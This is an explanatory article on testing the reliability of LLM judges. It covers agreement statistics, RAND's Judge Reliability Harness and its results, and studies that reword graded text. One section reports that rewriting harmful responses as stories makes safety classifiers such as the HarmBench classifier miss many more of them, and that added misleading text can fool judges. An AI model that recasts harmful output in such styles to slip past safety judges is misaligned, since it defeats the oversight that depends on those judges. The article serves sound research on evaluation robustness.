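# Format, Paraphrase and Calibration Tests for LLM Judges

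## What an LLM judge is and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades text, usually written by another language model. Its prompt contains the text, instructions and often a rubric, which lists the criteria for the grade. The judge returns a score, a label or a choice between two responses. Strictly speaking, the judge is the model, prompt and rubric together, because the same model can grade quite differently under a different prompt.

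Developers and researchers use LLM judges to compare models, check a product's output and measure how often a model does something harmful. These uses depend on the judges working, so researchers have started to test them. A tester might insert blank lines into a response, reword the response or the judge's instructions, or check calibration, which is roughly whether a score of 4 out of 5 means what it should.

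In pointwise grading, the judge scores one response at a time. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* describes an app that writes company mottos. For a sports brand named Kinetica, the app produces "Unlock your kinetic potential", and the judge marks the motto PASS or FAIL for its fit with the brand. Other pointwise judges give a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a shopper buys five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The first assistant answered $115 and the second $295. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, correctly wrote the sum as 100 + 90 + 90 but gave the total as 295 and chose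 the second assistant. GPT-4 gave the correct answer, $280, when asked the question separately. Both responses were wrong, which a reader could not tell from the verdict alone.

The number of pairwise comparisons per question grows quickly as models are added, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Pointwise grading needs only one call per response, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences in quality, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

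### Why evaluations use judges in place of people

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a travel blog post or a piece of legal advice, because there is no single correct text to compare the response with. Older automatic metrics count the words a response shares with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended questions. People can grade these responses, but they are slow and expensive.

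Zheng and colleagues made the early case for using a model instead. They collected answers from six models to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 85% of the votes in which neither side declared a tie, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. These well-known figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties are included and GPT-4's verdict is counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers. Random voting would give 33% on this second measure. On both measures, GPT-4 agreed with a human about as often as another human did, and it could grade as many answers as the budget allowed.

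Safety evaluations have the same problem of scale. HarmBench tests whether a model's response to a harmful request violates a safety policy. AgentHarm tests whether a model complies with harmful requests that take several steps to carry out. A judge can label each response yes or no, and the share of yeses becomes the published result. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators rarely measure the judge's reliability or report it beside that result. If the judge misses a harmful answer because of an odd layout, the safety figure includes that mistake.

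### Tests that keep the meaning and tests that change it

A judge harness is software that builds test items for a judge, runs the judge on them and reports how well it did. Dev and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, released one in March 2026. Their paper names two kinds of test that recur across the field.

A consistency test changes a response without changing its meaning, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. For example, if a model refuses to help with a fraud and the judge calls the response safe, the judge should still call it safe after the tester adds blank lines. A discriminative test changes the meaning, so the judge should give a different verdict. If the tester rewrites the refusal so that the model explains how to commit the fraud, the judge should now call the response unsafe.

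A harness needs both consistency tests and discriminative tests. A judge that gives every response 3 out of 5 passes every consistency test, because changing the layout or wording never changes its score. It is useless, but only a discriminative test, in which a tester has deliberately spoiled a response, would show this. A judge that marks down anything with signs of editing would catch every spoiled response, but it would also mark down harmless paraphrases. With fifty tests of each kind, both judges would have an overall pass rate of 50%, which is a reason to distrust any report that averages the two kinds of test.

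*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier version of its test set that put the correct response first in every pairwise item. A judge that always answered "A" was therefore indistinguishable from a perfect one, and most judges received perfect stability scores that reflected the layout of the items. The researchers withdrew that version and rebuilt the set to present every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" gets half the answers right.

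The idea behind these tests comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) asked how to check a program whose output is hard to confirm. For example, if a program finds the shortest path through a large network where every link runs both ways, a tester can check that the distance from a to c equals the distance from c to a. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models, including programs that label text as positive or negative. Their invariance tests swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, which should not change the label. Their directional expectation tests added an insult such as "You are lame", which should not make the tweet more positive. Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of the place-name swaps and 34.6% of the tests with an added negative phrase. Consistency and discriminative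 tests apply the same two ideas to a judge.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings jump randomly cannot be usefully accurate either, so validity requires reliability.

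The bookshop judge could have been reliable in this way by choosing $295 on every run. JudgeSense's stability score does not use the correct label, and Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that is wrong on every item, in the same way under both wordings, scores a perfect 1.0. Position bias, the tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt, can also persist through any number of identical reruns, because averaging over many runs cancels random errors but not a constant bias.

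Measuring a judge's validity requires an external standard, normally human labels, which have limits too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 matched the human choice on 83% of untied items and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026 on 85%. On JudgeBench, which has labels for objective correctness, the same two models scored 67% and 96%. The newer model is therefore much better at judging correctness, but its MT-Bench score is only two points higher. The most likely explanation is that two human labellers on MT-Bench agree only about 80% of the time, which limits how much higher a better judge can score.

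The literature does not keep reliability and accuracy apart. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats accuracy as one component of "reliability", alongside robustness to bias and two other properties. RAND's harness also classes its discriminative tests as reliability tests, although they check whether the judge gets the right answer. In a given paper, a "reliable" judge may therefore be stable, accurate, or both, and the reader has to check the metric to see which.

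### The repeat baseline

Suppose a judge changes its verdict on 12% of items when a tester rewords the instructions. The new wording may be the cause, or the judge may change its verdict on 12% of items between any two runs, even when the instructions stay the same.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences in the hardware can change a close decision. The repeat baseline measures this noise by how often a judge agrees with itself when given exactly the same input again. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran fixed prompts five times and found agreement of 0.89 at a temperature close to zero and 0.39 at 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

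Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. For one judge, the figure reached 56% on the least consistent of the 29 questions, which was possible because ties counted as a third outcome. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so this is not quite a repeat baseline, and some of the disagreement may be position bias. The pairs were also chosen to be close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and a judge's verdicts would be expected to vary more between two good answers than between a good one and a bad one.

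To find what rewording costs, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the baseline:

effect of rewording = agreement across two wordings − agreement on an exact repeat

The results for two judges show why agreement between wordings should be compared with agreement on exact repeats. The task was to rate the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. When the wording stayed the same, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave the same score on every repeat, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on only 67.0%. When the wording changed, Llama gave the same score slightly more often than DeepSeek, for 66.8% of the summaries against 61.6%. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 5.4 for DeepSeek, and with 250 summaries the 5.4-point drop is too small to distinguish from zero.

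The DeepSeek figure does not show that DeepSeek is robust to wording, because a noisy judge has less agreement to lose when the wording changes. A judge that picked a score from 1 to 5 at random would agree with itself 20% of the time both on exact repeats and across wordings, so subtracting one rate from the other would show no effect of rewording. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result when the repeat baseline falls below 90%, and they set the DeepSeek figure aside.

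### Measuring agreement

Most of these tests end by comparing two lists of verdicts. Agreement is evidence of validity if the lists come from a judge and a human, and of reliability if they come from the same judge on two occasions, but it is calculated the same way in both cases.

The obvious statistic is the share of items on which the two lists match, but a poor judge can still score high on it. The Chrome guide gives the example of a test set in which 90% of the outputs should get a PASS. A judge that always answers PASS scores 90% on this set without catching any bad outputs.

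Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share that would match if each rater assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items, and each passes 80% of items. By chance they would both pass an item 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53, which is below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 0.61. If each rater had passed half the items, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. For the lazy judge, observed and chance agreement are both 0.90, so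 kappa is 0.

Raw agreement and kappa can be compared only when they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 of their judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. Chance correction alone probably does not explain such a wide gap, since 85% agreement on two evenly split labels should give a kappa of about 0.70. Their raw figure excludes items that humans called a tie, but their kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, arguing that balance raises chance agreement. In the worked example above, however, chance agreement was lower with balanced labels (0.50) than with lopsided ones (0.68).

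Kappa in its basic form also treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version penalises disagreements by their distance. For scores on an ordered scale, Dev and colleagues report two other statistics as well. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score x and the reference score y, in points on the scale:

MAE = (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

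The concordance correlation coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores lie to the line of exact equality:

CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The covariance, cov, measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and var is the spread of each set. The last term in the denominator lowers the coefficient when one rater scores higher on average than the other, a difference that an ordinary correlation ignores. Suppose the reference scores for five essays are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and a judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the concordance correlation is 0.8, the mean absolute error is one point, and the share of exact matches is zero.

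## RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

The Judge Reliability Harness is open-source software that tests an LLM judge on data the user supplies. Dev and colleagues released the code under the MIT licence on 23 February 2026 and described it in a paper the following month. The US government sponsored the work. According to RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview*, the tool was built because agreement with human raters on a small sample is weak evidence of how a judge will behave when the layout, wording or length of a response changes.

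The harness can test judges that give a yes-or-no verdict and judges that give a score on a scale. It can test either kind on single responses or on agent transcripts, which are records of a model working through a multi-step task, often with tools such as a web browser.

### From seed data to a report

A run starts with a spreadsheet of real examples, called seed data, from which the harness builds its tests. Each row has a request, a response and an expected verdict. For HarmBench, the request is a harmful prompt, the response is a model's reply, and the expected verdict is the consensus of human labellers. The user also supplies the judge's instructions and rubric as text files.

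Next, a language model edits a seed response, following an instruction for one kind of edit, such as rewording the text. A second model call checks the result. Users can choose different models for editing and checking, but the sample configuration in RAND's *User Guide* uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for both tasks and as the judge. According to RAND's *Developer Guide*, the check also reuses the judge's prompt templates.

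A person can then review the edited items before the judge scores them. RAND's *Quick Start* describes a browser screen where items appear as the generator produces them. The reviewer accepts, rejects or rewrites each item, and the harness drops the rejected ones. This review is useful because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning would otherwise count against a judge that correctly detected the change. Users can turn the screen off for unattended runs, and the harness then accepts every item unchanged.

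Finally, the harness runs the judge on the surviving items and compares its verdicts with the expected ones. The default metric is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match exactly. The harness writes the edited items, the judge's scores and a summary report to separate files, and can chart each judge's cost against its results.

### The edits to single responses

RAND's *Reliability Tests* defines each edit, including the label flip, which is the discriminative test for single responses. The generator rewrites a response to contradict the original while keeping its topic, tone and structure, and it may not add disclaimers. A harmful response should become harmless, or vice versa, so the expected verdict also switches.

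However, contradicting a response does not always change its label. Suppose a harmful answer tells the reader to store two chemicals together. The contradiction, "never store these two chemicals together", still reveals which pair is dangerous, so a judge could reasonably call both versions harmful. Validation or human review should reject an item like this, but if it gets through, the harness will count that judgment as a mistake.

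Three tests of format invariance change only the whitespace:

- The first adds blank lines between sentences or paragraphs.
- The second scatters extra spaces within sentences.
- The third adds tabs or other indentation at the start of lines.

A short script could make all three edits without changing any words. The harness instead uses the generator model for these and the other basic edits, so a reviewer has to check that the model did not also tidy up the text.

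The response paraphrase test rewords a response with synonyms, a new order or equivalent expressions. Another test lengthens the response with more explanation but keeps all the facts, to see whether the judge favours long answers. A separate test condenses the response but keeps the key information, to see whether the judge penalises short ones.

Two tests resubmit the response to the judge unchanged. The one in the published results, which RAND calls stochastic stability, duplicates seed rows across several random seeds and repetitions to check whether the judge scores identical input consistently. The sample configuration sets both the number of seeds and the number of repetitions to 1, so a user who wants repeats has to raise at least one of them.

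The harness can also write new responses aimed at each score on a rubric.

### Editing an agent transcript

Agent transcripts need a more elaborate procedure, because a violation may be a single bad step among dozens of good ones. The harness reads transcripts from Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes how the harness then combines several model calls.

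A planner reads the rubric and the assistant's side of the conversation and proposes which turns to change so that the conversation breaks a rule. If the rubric forbids certain tools, the planner might pick a turn where the assistant could plausibly have used one. The harness discards any step that points to a nonexistent turn or to a message from someone other than the assistant. An editor then rewrites the chosen turns one at a time, using the plan, the earlier edits and a running summary of the conversation. If an edit fails, the process stops. An optional verifier reads the finished transcript and confirms that it now breaks the rule.

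A companion test, agent positives, supplies transcripts that should pass. The harness either keeps an original transcript that the verifier has passed or makes small edits and checks that the transcript still passes. Without these transcripts, a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

A developer with a handful of clean transcripts can produce matching transcripts with known violations, which would be slow to write by hand. Few judge harnesses can do this, and it is probably the most valuable part of the software. The weak point is the verifier, because if it misses a subtle violation, the item never reaches the judge. The finished set therefore tends to contain violations that at least one language model can spot.

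### The experiment and its results

Dev and colleagues tried the harness on judges built from four models released in 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. For the agent transcripts, they replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Claude Opus 4.5.

Of the four benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm concern harmful requests, and FORTRESS covers risks to national security and public safety. In all three, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes the fourth, PERSUADE, as more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) explains that trained human coders gave each essay a single overall score from 1 to 6. The judge has to match that score.

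The table gives the four judges' average accuracy, in percent, on each test of single responses. A dash means the paper lists no average for that test.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
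| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter version | 47.5 | – | 72.5 |
| Label flip | – | 63.3 | 50.0 |

On the FORTRESS label flip test, the judges averaged only 50%, no better than chance, and individual judges ranged from 30% to 70%. Either the judges often failed to notice that a response had changed from harmful to harmless, or the generator often failed to change it. The generator may also have refused to turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. The averages cannot separate these explanations.

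On AgentHarm, each judge graded 16 transcripts with an inserted violation and 16 that should pass. The paper gives rates, which convert to these counts:

| Judge | Violations missed | Good transcripts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) | 90.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 16 (31.3%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) | 81.3% |
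| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) | 81.3% |

Dev and colleagues read this as opposite failings: Claude misses subtle violations, and Gemini flags innocent transcripts. They are right to report the two rates separately, because Claude and Gemini have the same overall accuracy and a developer would want to know which mistake to expect. But each contrast rests on three transcripts. Even if Claude missed the same two violations as GPT-4o and three more, chance would produce a gap at least that lopsided between two equally good judges a quarter of the time. The best panel of three judges also scored 90.6%, no better than GPT-4o or Llama alone.

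Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge is uniformly reliable, that cheaper models can match expensive ones, and that formatting changes lower reliability more than wording changes do. The last finding is the most surprising. If blank lines reduce a judge's reliability more than a full rewrite does, a model could gain or lose places on a leaderboard because of how it lays out its answers.

### What the expected verdict adds to the score

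The raw averages on two benchmarks seem to support the conclusion about formatting. On PERSUADE, the judges averaged 42.5% over the three whitespace tests and 60.0% on paraphrases. On HarmBench, they averaged 55.6% and 71.7%. Dev and colleagues note that FORTRESS is an exception.

These percentages measure how often the judge's verdict on the edited text matched the expected one, not how often an edit changed the verdict. A judge that disagrees with the human graders on most essays will score badly on the whitespace tests even if whitespace doesn't affect its verdicts.

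For example, suppose a judge matches the human score on four out of ten essays. A tester adds blank lines to all ten, and the judge gives each essay the same score as before. Its format invariance is perfect, but the harness reports 40%.

The opposite error is possible too. Let *a* be the judge's accuracy on the original responses, *f* the share of its right verdicts that an edit turns wrong, and *g* the share of its wrong verdicts that the edit turns right. Then:

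accuracy after the edit = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

If a judge is right on 70% of the originals and the edit changes none of its verdicts, its accuracy after the edit is still 70%. If the edit instead overturns 30% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, the accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 70%, even though 42% of the verdicts have changed. The harness would give the judge the same score in both cases.

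The same problem affects the test with identical repeats. According to RAND, the harness compares every score with the expected column, although the test's stated purpose implies comparing a judge's repeated scores with one another. The paper's results for PERSUADE fit RAND's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 20% on the repeats, but its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected ones and were off by 0.9 points on average, which a judge scoring at random could not achieve. Claude evidently didn't contradict itself most of the time, but put the essays in nearly the same order as the human graders and tended to score them about a point higher or lower.

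The repeat test therefore measures the judge's ordinary accuracy on unedited text, not a repeat baseline. Results on the edited versions should be compared with that accuracy figure.

### Edited text compared with unedited text

Subtracting the repeat score from each of the others gives a rough estimate of what each edit did to accuracy, in percentage points:

| Edit | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
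|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | −2.5 | −6.5 | −10.8 |
| Extra spaces | +15.0 | −13.2 | −0.8 |
| Indentation | +2.5 | −18.2 | −3.3 |
| Paraphrase | +22.5 | +3.5 | −25.8 |

On PERSUADE, the judges did about as well with added blank lines or indentation as with the untouched essays, and 15 points better with extra spaces. Extra spaces are unlikely to help anyone grade an essay, so the gain suggests that these figures can vary considerably by chance.

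The average hides a difference between judges. The paper reports the lowest, highest and average score for each test and for each judge. These figures are enough to work out the four repeat scores on PERSUADE, which are 20% for Claude, 30% each for GPT-4o and Llama, and 70% for Gemini. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama did at least as well on every whitespace test as on the repeats. Gemini scored 10 to 30 points lower on all of the whitespace tests, so it is the only judge that formatting may have hurt on the essays.

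On FORTRESS, paraphrases reduced the judges' accuracy more than whitespace edits did, contrary to the conclusion. Paraphrases lowered it by 26 points, and whitespace edits lowered it by 1 to 11. Gemini's accuracy was 88% on the repeats and 40% on the paraphrases.

HarmBench offers the best evidence for the authors' view, because all three whitespace edits scored below the repeats, but paraphrase did not. The gap was very large for three of the judges. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini scored roughly 71%, 79% and 85% on the repeats, but between 40% and 47% after the generator scattered extra spaces through the text.

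Llama's results make this hard to accept at face value. It scored 38% on the unedited repeats, its worst result on the benchmark, and 93% with extra spaces, its best. Stray spaces seem unlikely to more than double a judge's accuracy. The two tests may instead have contained different mixes of harmful and harmless responses, which would explain all four judges' results if Llama leaned towards one verdict and the other three towards the other. A judge that tends to answer "harmful" will score higher on a set with more harmful responses, whatever the spacing. If so, the HarmBench gap has little to do with formatting. Settling the question would require the verdicts on individual items, not just the averages.

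The choice of metric also matters, because the same ten paraphrased essays make paraphrase look like the easiest edit by exact matches and the hardest by the concordance correlation, which takes the size of each error into account. Paraphrase had the lowest concordance of all the PERSUADE tests for Claude (0.13), Gemini (0.21) and Llama (0.45). For GPT-4o, blank lines had the lowest (0.55, against 0.74 for paraphrase).

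Claude, for example, matched the expected score on five or six of the ten paraphrased essays, but its average error across all ten was 1.2 points, or 12 points in total. The four or five misses must therefore have averaged between 2.4 and 3 points on a six-point scale, which is the difference between a poor essay and a good one.

Some of those essays may really have become better or worse. A language model that rewords a weak essay by a twelve-year-old will probably also correct the grammar and improve the vocabulary. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a study of automated scoring for student answers, notes that features of writing quality are a legitimate part of what a traditional writing assessment measures. A judge that raised its score for the improved version might be right, but the harness would still mark it wrong. Paraphrase is closer to a true consistency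 test for a safety benchmark, where the verdict depends on the content of the response.

The results do not support a general claim that formatting hurts judges more than paraphrase. PERSUADE shows no formatting effect on average, paraphrase appears to hurt judges more on FORTRESS, and the HarmBench figures contain an anomaly that needs explaining first. The abstract Dev and colleagues published with ICLR is more cautious than the paper's discussion. It describes the experiments as preliminary and lists formatting, paraphrasing and verbosity as changes that can cause failures, without ranking them.

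### Whitespace and typos

Dev and colleagues also suggest that, because formatting did more damage than changes of meaning, natural human errors such as typos are more likely to disrupt a judge. None of the edits tests this. Unlike a blank line, a typo changes the letters of a word and can make it ambiguous or turn it into another word. A typo can also break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, the short chunks of text that make up a language model's input.

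*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested actual typos, among other changes to students' answers, and measured how well a model still graded them. Typos measurably lowered performance, as did the errors that scanning software makes when it misreads a page. Paraphrasing and odd characters had almost no effect, or a slightly positive one. These results agree with the RAND paper's guess about typos. But swapping words for synonyms lowered performance the most, and two of the wrongly rejected answers showed that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar. Whether a wording edit is harmless depends on how well it is done, which is another reason to be wary of ranking "formatting" against "wording" as categories.

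### How much ten items can show

Most of the scores behind these comparisons come from very few items. On PERSUADE and FORTRESS, the judges' scores on the edited responses are multiples of 10%, which implies ten items per test. HarmBench has scores such as 53.33% and 93.33%, which are 8 and 14 out of 15. The repeat tests used more verdicts, since a score such as 38.00% on HarmBench cannot come from 15 single verdicts. But more verdicts on the same few responses do not make up for the small sample.

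A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty such a small sample leaves. For a proportion *p* observed on *n* items, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If a judge gets 5 out of 10 right, p is 0.5 and n is 10, so the formula gives (0.692 ± 0.365) / 1.384, or about 24% to 76%. A judge whose true accuracy is 30% or 70% could easily get this result.

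The score of 8 out of 15 on HarmBench has an interval of 30% to 75%, which is hardly better. Llama's 10 out of 10 on FORTRESS with extra spaces is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%.

The textbook formula, which assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, would have given Llama an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten items cannot prove that a judge never errs. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations, each with 3 to 100 items and a known true accuracy. The Wilson interval contained the true accuracy about as often as it should at every size. The textbook interval contained it too rarely, as did the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data.

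The harness offers bootstrap resampling, which in the sample configuration draws 10% of the items ten times. On a ten-item test, each draw would contain one item, so every resampled accuracy would be either 0% or 100%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for small evaluations and presents software that reports no statistics on fewer than 15 items. The PERSUADE and FORTRESS tests would fall below that limit.

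An average over four judges that all grade the same ten essays is less precise than an average over 40 separate essays, because one essay with a debatable human score can count against every judge.

Small samples also weaken the finding that no judge is uniformly reliable. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% on every kind of edit would have an 8% chance of getting five or fewer items right on a test of ten. Over eight independent tests, it would have a 48% chance of scoring that low at least once, and so appearing to have a weak spot despite its uniform accuracy.

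The paper also compares how widely each judge's scores vary from test to test. On PERSUADE, Gemini had the smallest standard deviation, 11 points, and on HarmBench it had the largest, 17 points. Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness depends on the task. But chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 16 points for ten-item tests with a true accuracy of 50%, and about 13 points for 15-item tests at 62%. These figures assume that each test draws its own items, and would be smaller if the tests share seed responses. Even so, the observed spreads are close enough to the chance values that they offer little support for a difference between tasks.

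The price comparison is more reliable. The paper divides the cost of running each judge by its average accuracy, and by this measure Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 22 times as expensive as Llama 4 Maverick. Llama also had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS and came within a point of Gemini on PERSUADE. These averages mix consistency tests with discriminative ones and rest on the same small samples, but they still give developers good reason to try a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one.

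### Using the harness to measure invariance

A better design compares the judge's verdict on each edited response with its own verdict on the original. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* used this design to test a scoring system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, measuring how much the system's score changed when a student's response was altered. If the system was too harsh on a student, it was too harsh on both versions, and the error cancels out.

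RAND's software can apparently do something very similar. If a dataset has no expected column, one setting makes the harness grade the original responses with an LLM judge and use those grades as the expected ones. This is a poor substitute for human labels in a test of accuracy, because the judge's mistakes become the answer key, but it is what a consistency test needs. If the same judge grades the originals and the edited versions, "accuracy" on the whitespace tests becomes the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The test with identical repeats then provides a real baseline, and the tester can subtract one result from the other. Only the discriminative tests would still need human labels.

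A user who did this would also want many more items. A test needs about 380 to narrow the 95% interval to five points on either side of a score near 50%. Running the judge on that many would still be fairly cheap. The paper's cost figures imply that the most expensive run on single responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench, cost about $2 for the full set of tests. Scaling each test from 15 items to 380 would bring that to roughly $54. The human review would be a bigger obstacle, since a person would have to read hundreds of paraphrases beside their originals to check that the meaning was unchanged.

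## Rewriting the text being judged

Adding blank lines to a response doesn't change its wording, but two language models rarely answer in the same words. One may write bullet points and another long paragraphs, and a judge has to compare their content despite the difference in style. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 rewrote whole texts in a new style, tried to keep the content the same, and measured how the verdicts changed.

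### Safety judges and storytelling

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source models that detect harmful content: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier. The test used 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response safe or unsafe, and 50 of the 100 were unsafe by majority vote.

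Another model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote every response as a bullet list, as a formal news report and as a story. It was told to keep the meaning, keywords and information. In one example, it turned a list of ways to infiltrate a government agency into a story about "sinister forces" but still named the same methods.

The story style did the most damage:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 50 (original → story) | Safe responses flagged, of 50 (original → story) |
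|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it labels safe, rose from 12% to 36%. The news style raised it from 12% to 24% but hardly changed the other judges' rates. Bullet points improved every judge's accuracy, but only by one or two responses out of 100.

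Twelve extra misses out of 50 are unlikely to be chance. Even if the classifier caught all six responses it had originally missed and missed 18 new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. WildGuard's increase is much less certain because it rests on five responses. Llama Guard became stricter, flagging three more safe responses, so stories do not make every safety judge more lenient.

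Eiras and colleagues also show that text added to a response to mislead the judge can cause far more errors than a style change not meant to mislead it.

### From missed responses to a reported harm rate

The harm rate that a safety benchmark reports depends on both kinds of error. Let *h* be the true share of harmful responses, FNR the false negative rate, and FPR the false positive rate, which is the share of safe responses the judge flags. On average:

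reported rate = h × (1 − FNR) + (1 − h) × FPR

In this test, *h* is 50%. The HarmBench classifier reports 55% for the original responses and 39% for the stories. A model that answered with stories would therefore look 16 points safer, even though the harmful content was the same.

Style could also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gives harmful answers in ordinary prose to 40% of requests, and model B gives harmful answers in the form of stories to 60%. With the error rates above, the classifier would flag 48% of A's answers and 44% of B's as harmful, so the more harmful model would look safer.

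A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct the reported figure by solving for *h*:

h = (reported rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

But the error rates have to come from responses in the same style. If the tester measured them on the original responses and applied them to the stories, the correction would turn the reported 39% into 26%, even further from the true 50%.

All this assumes that the stories are as harmful as the originals. To check, Eiras and colleagues collected new human labels for the rewritten responses without showing the old ones. The new labels matched the old on 100% of the bullet lists and stories and 99% of the news reports. This is the right check for a yes-or-no verdict because a person answers the same question as the judge, though the labels seem to come from a single annotator. It would not be enough for a judge that rates harm from 1 to 10, because a story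 that loses practical detail can be less harmful than the original and still be labelled harmful.

### Judges that grade peer reviews

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, CIKM, November 2026) studied judges that grade peer reviews of conference submissions. It used 674 human reviews and 4,044 rewrites by language models. The rewrites were meant to change the wording but keep the reviewer's judgments, arguments and recommendations.

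OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored the reviews on 29 metrics from four existing grading systems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the scoring. The metrics included constructiveness, analytical depth and the number of suggestions an author could act on. The researchers left out metrics meant to measure style, such as clarity.

They asked two questions about each metric. Surface sensitivity means that rewriting shifts the scores consistently in one direction, which they tested by subtracting the original's score from each rewrite's score. Robustness means that the average shift is small enough to ignore. A metric counted as robust if a statistical test showed that:

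|mean difference| < 0.2 × standard deviation of the differences

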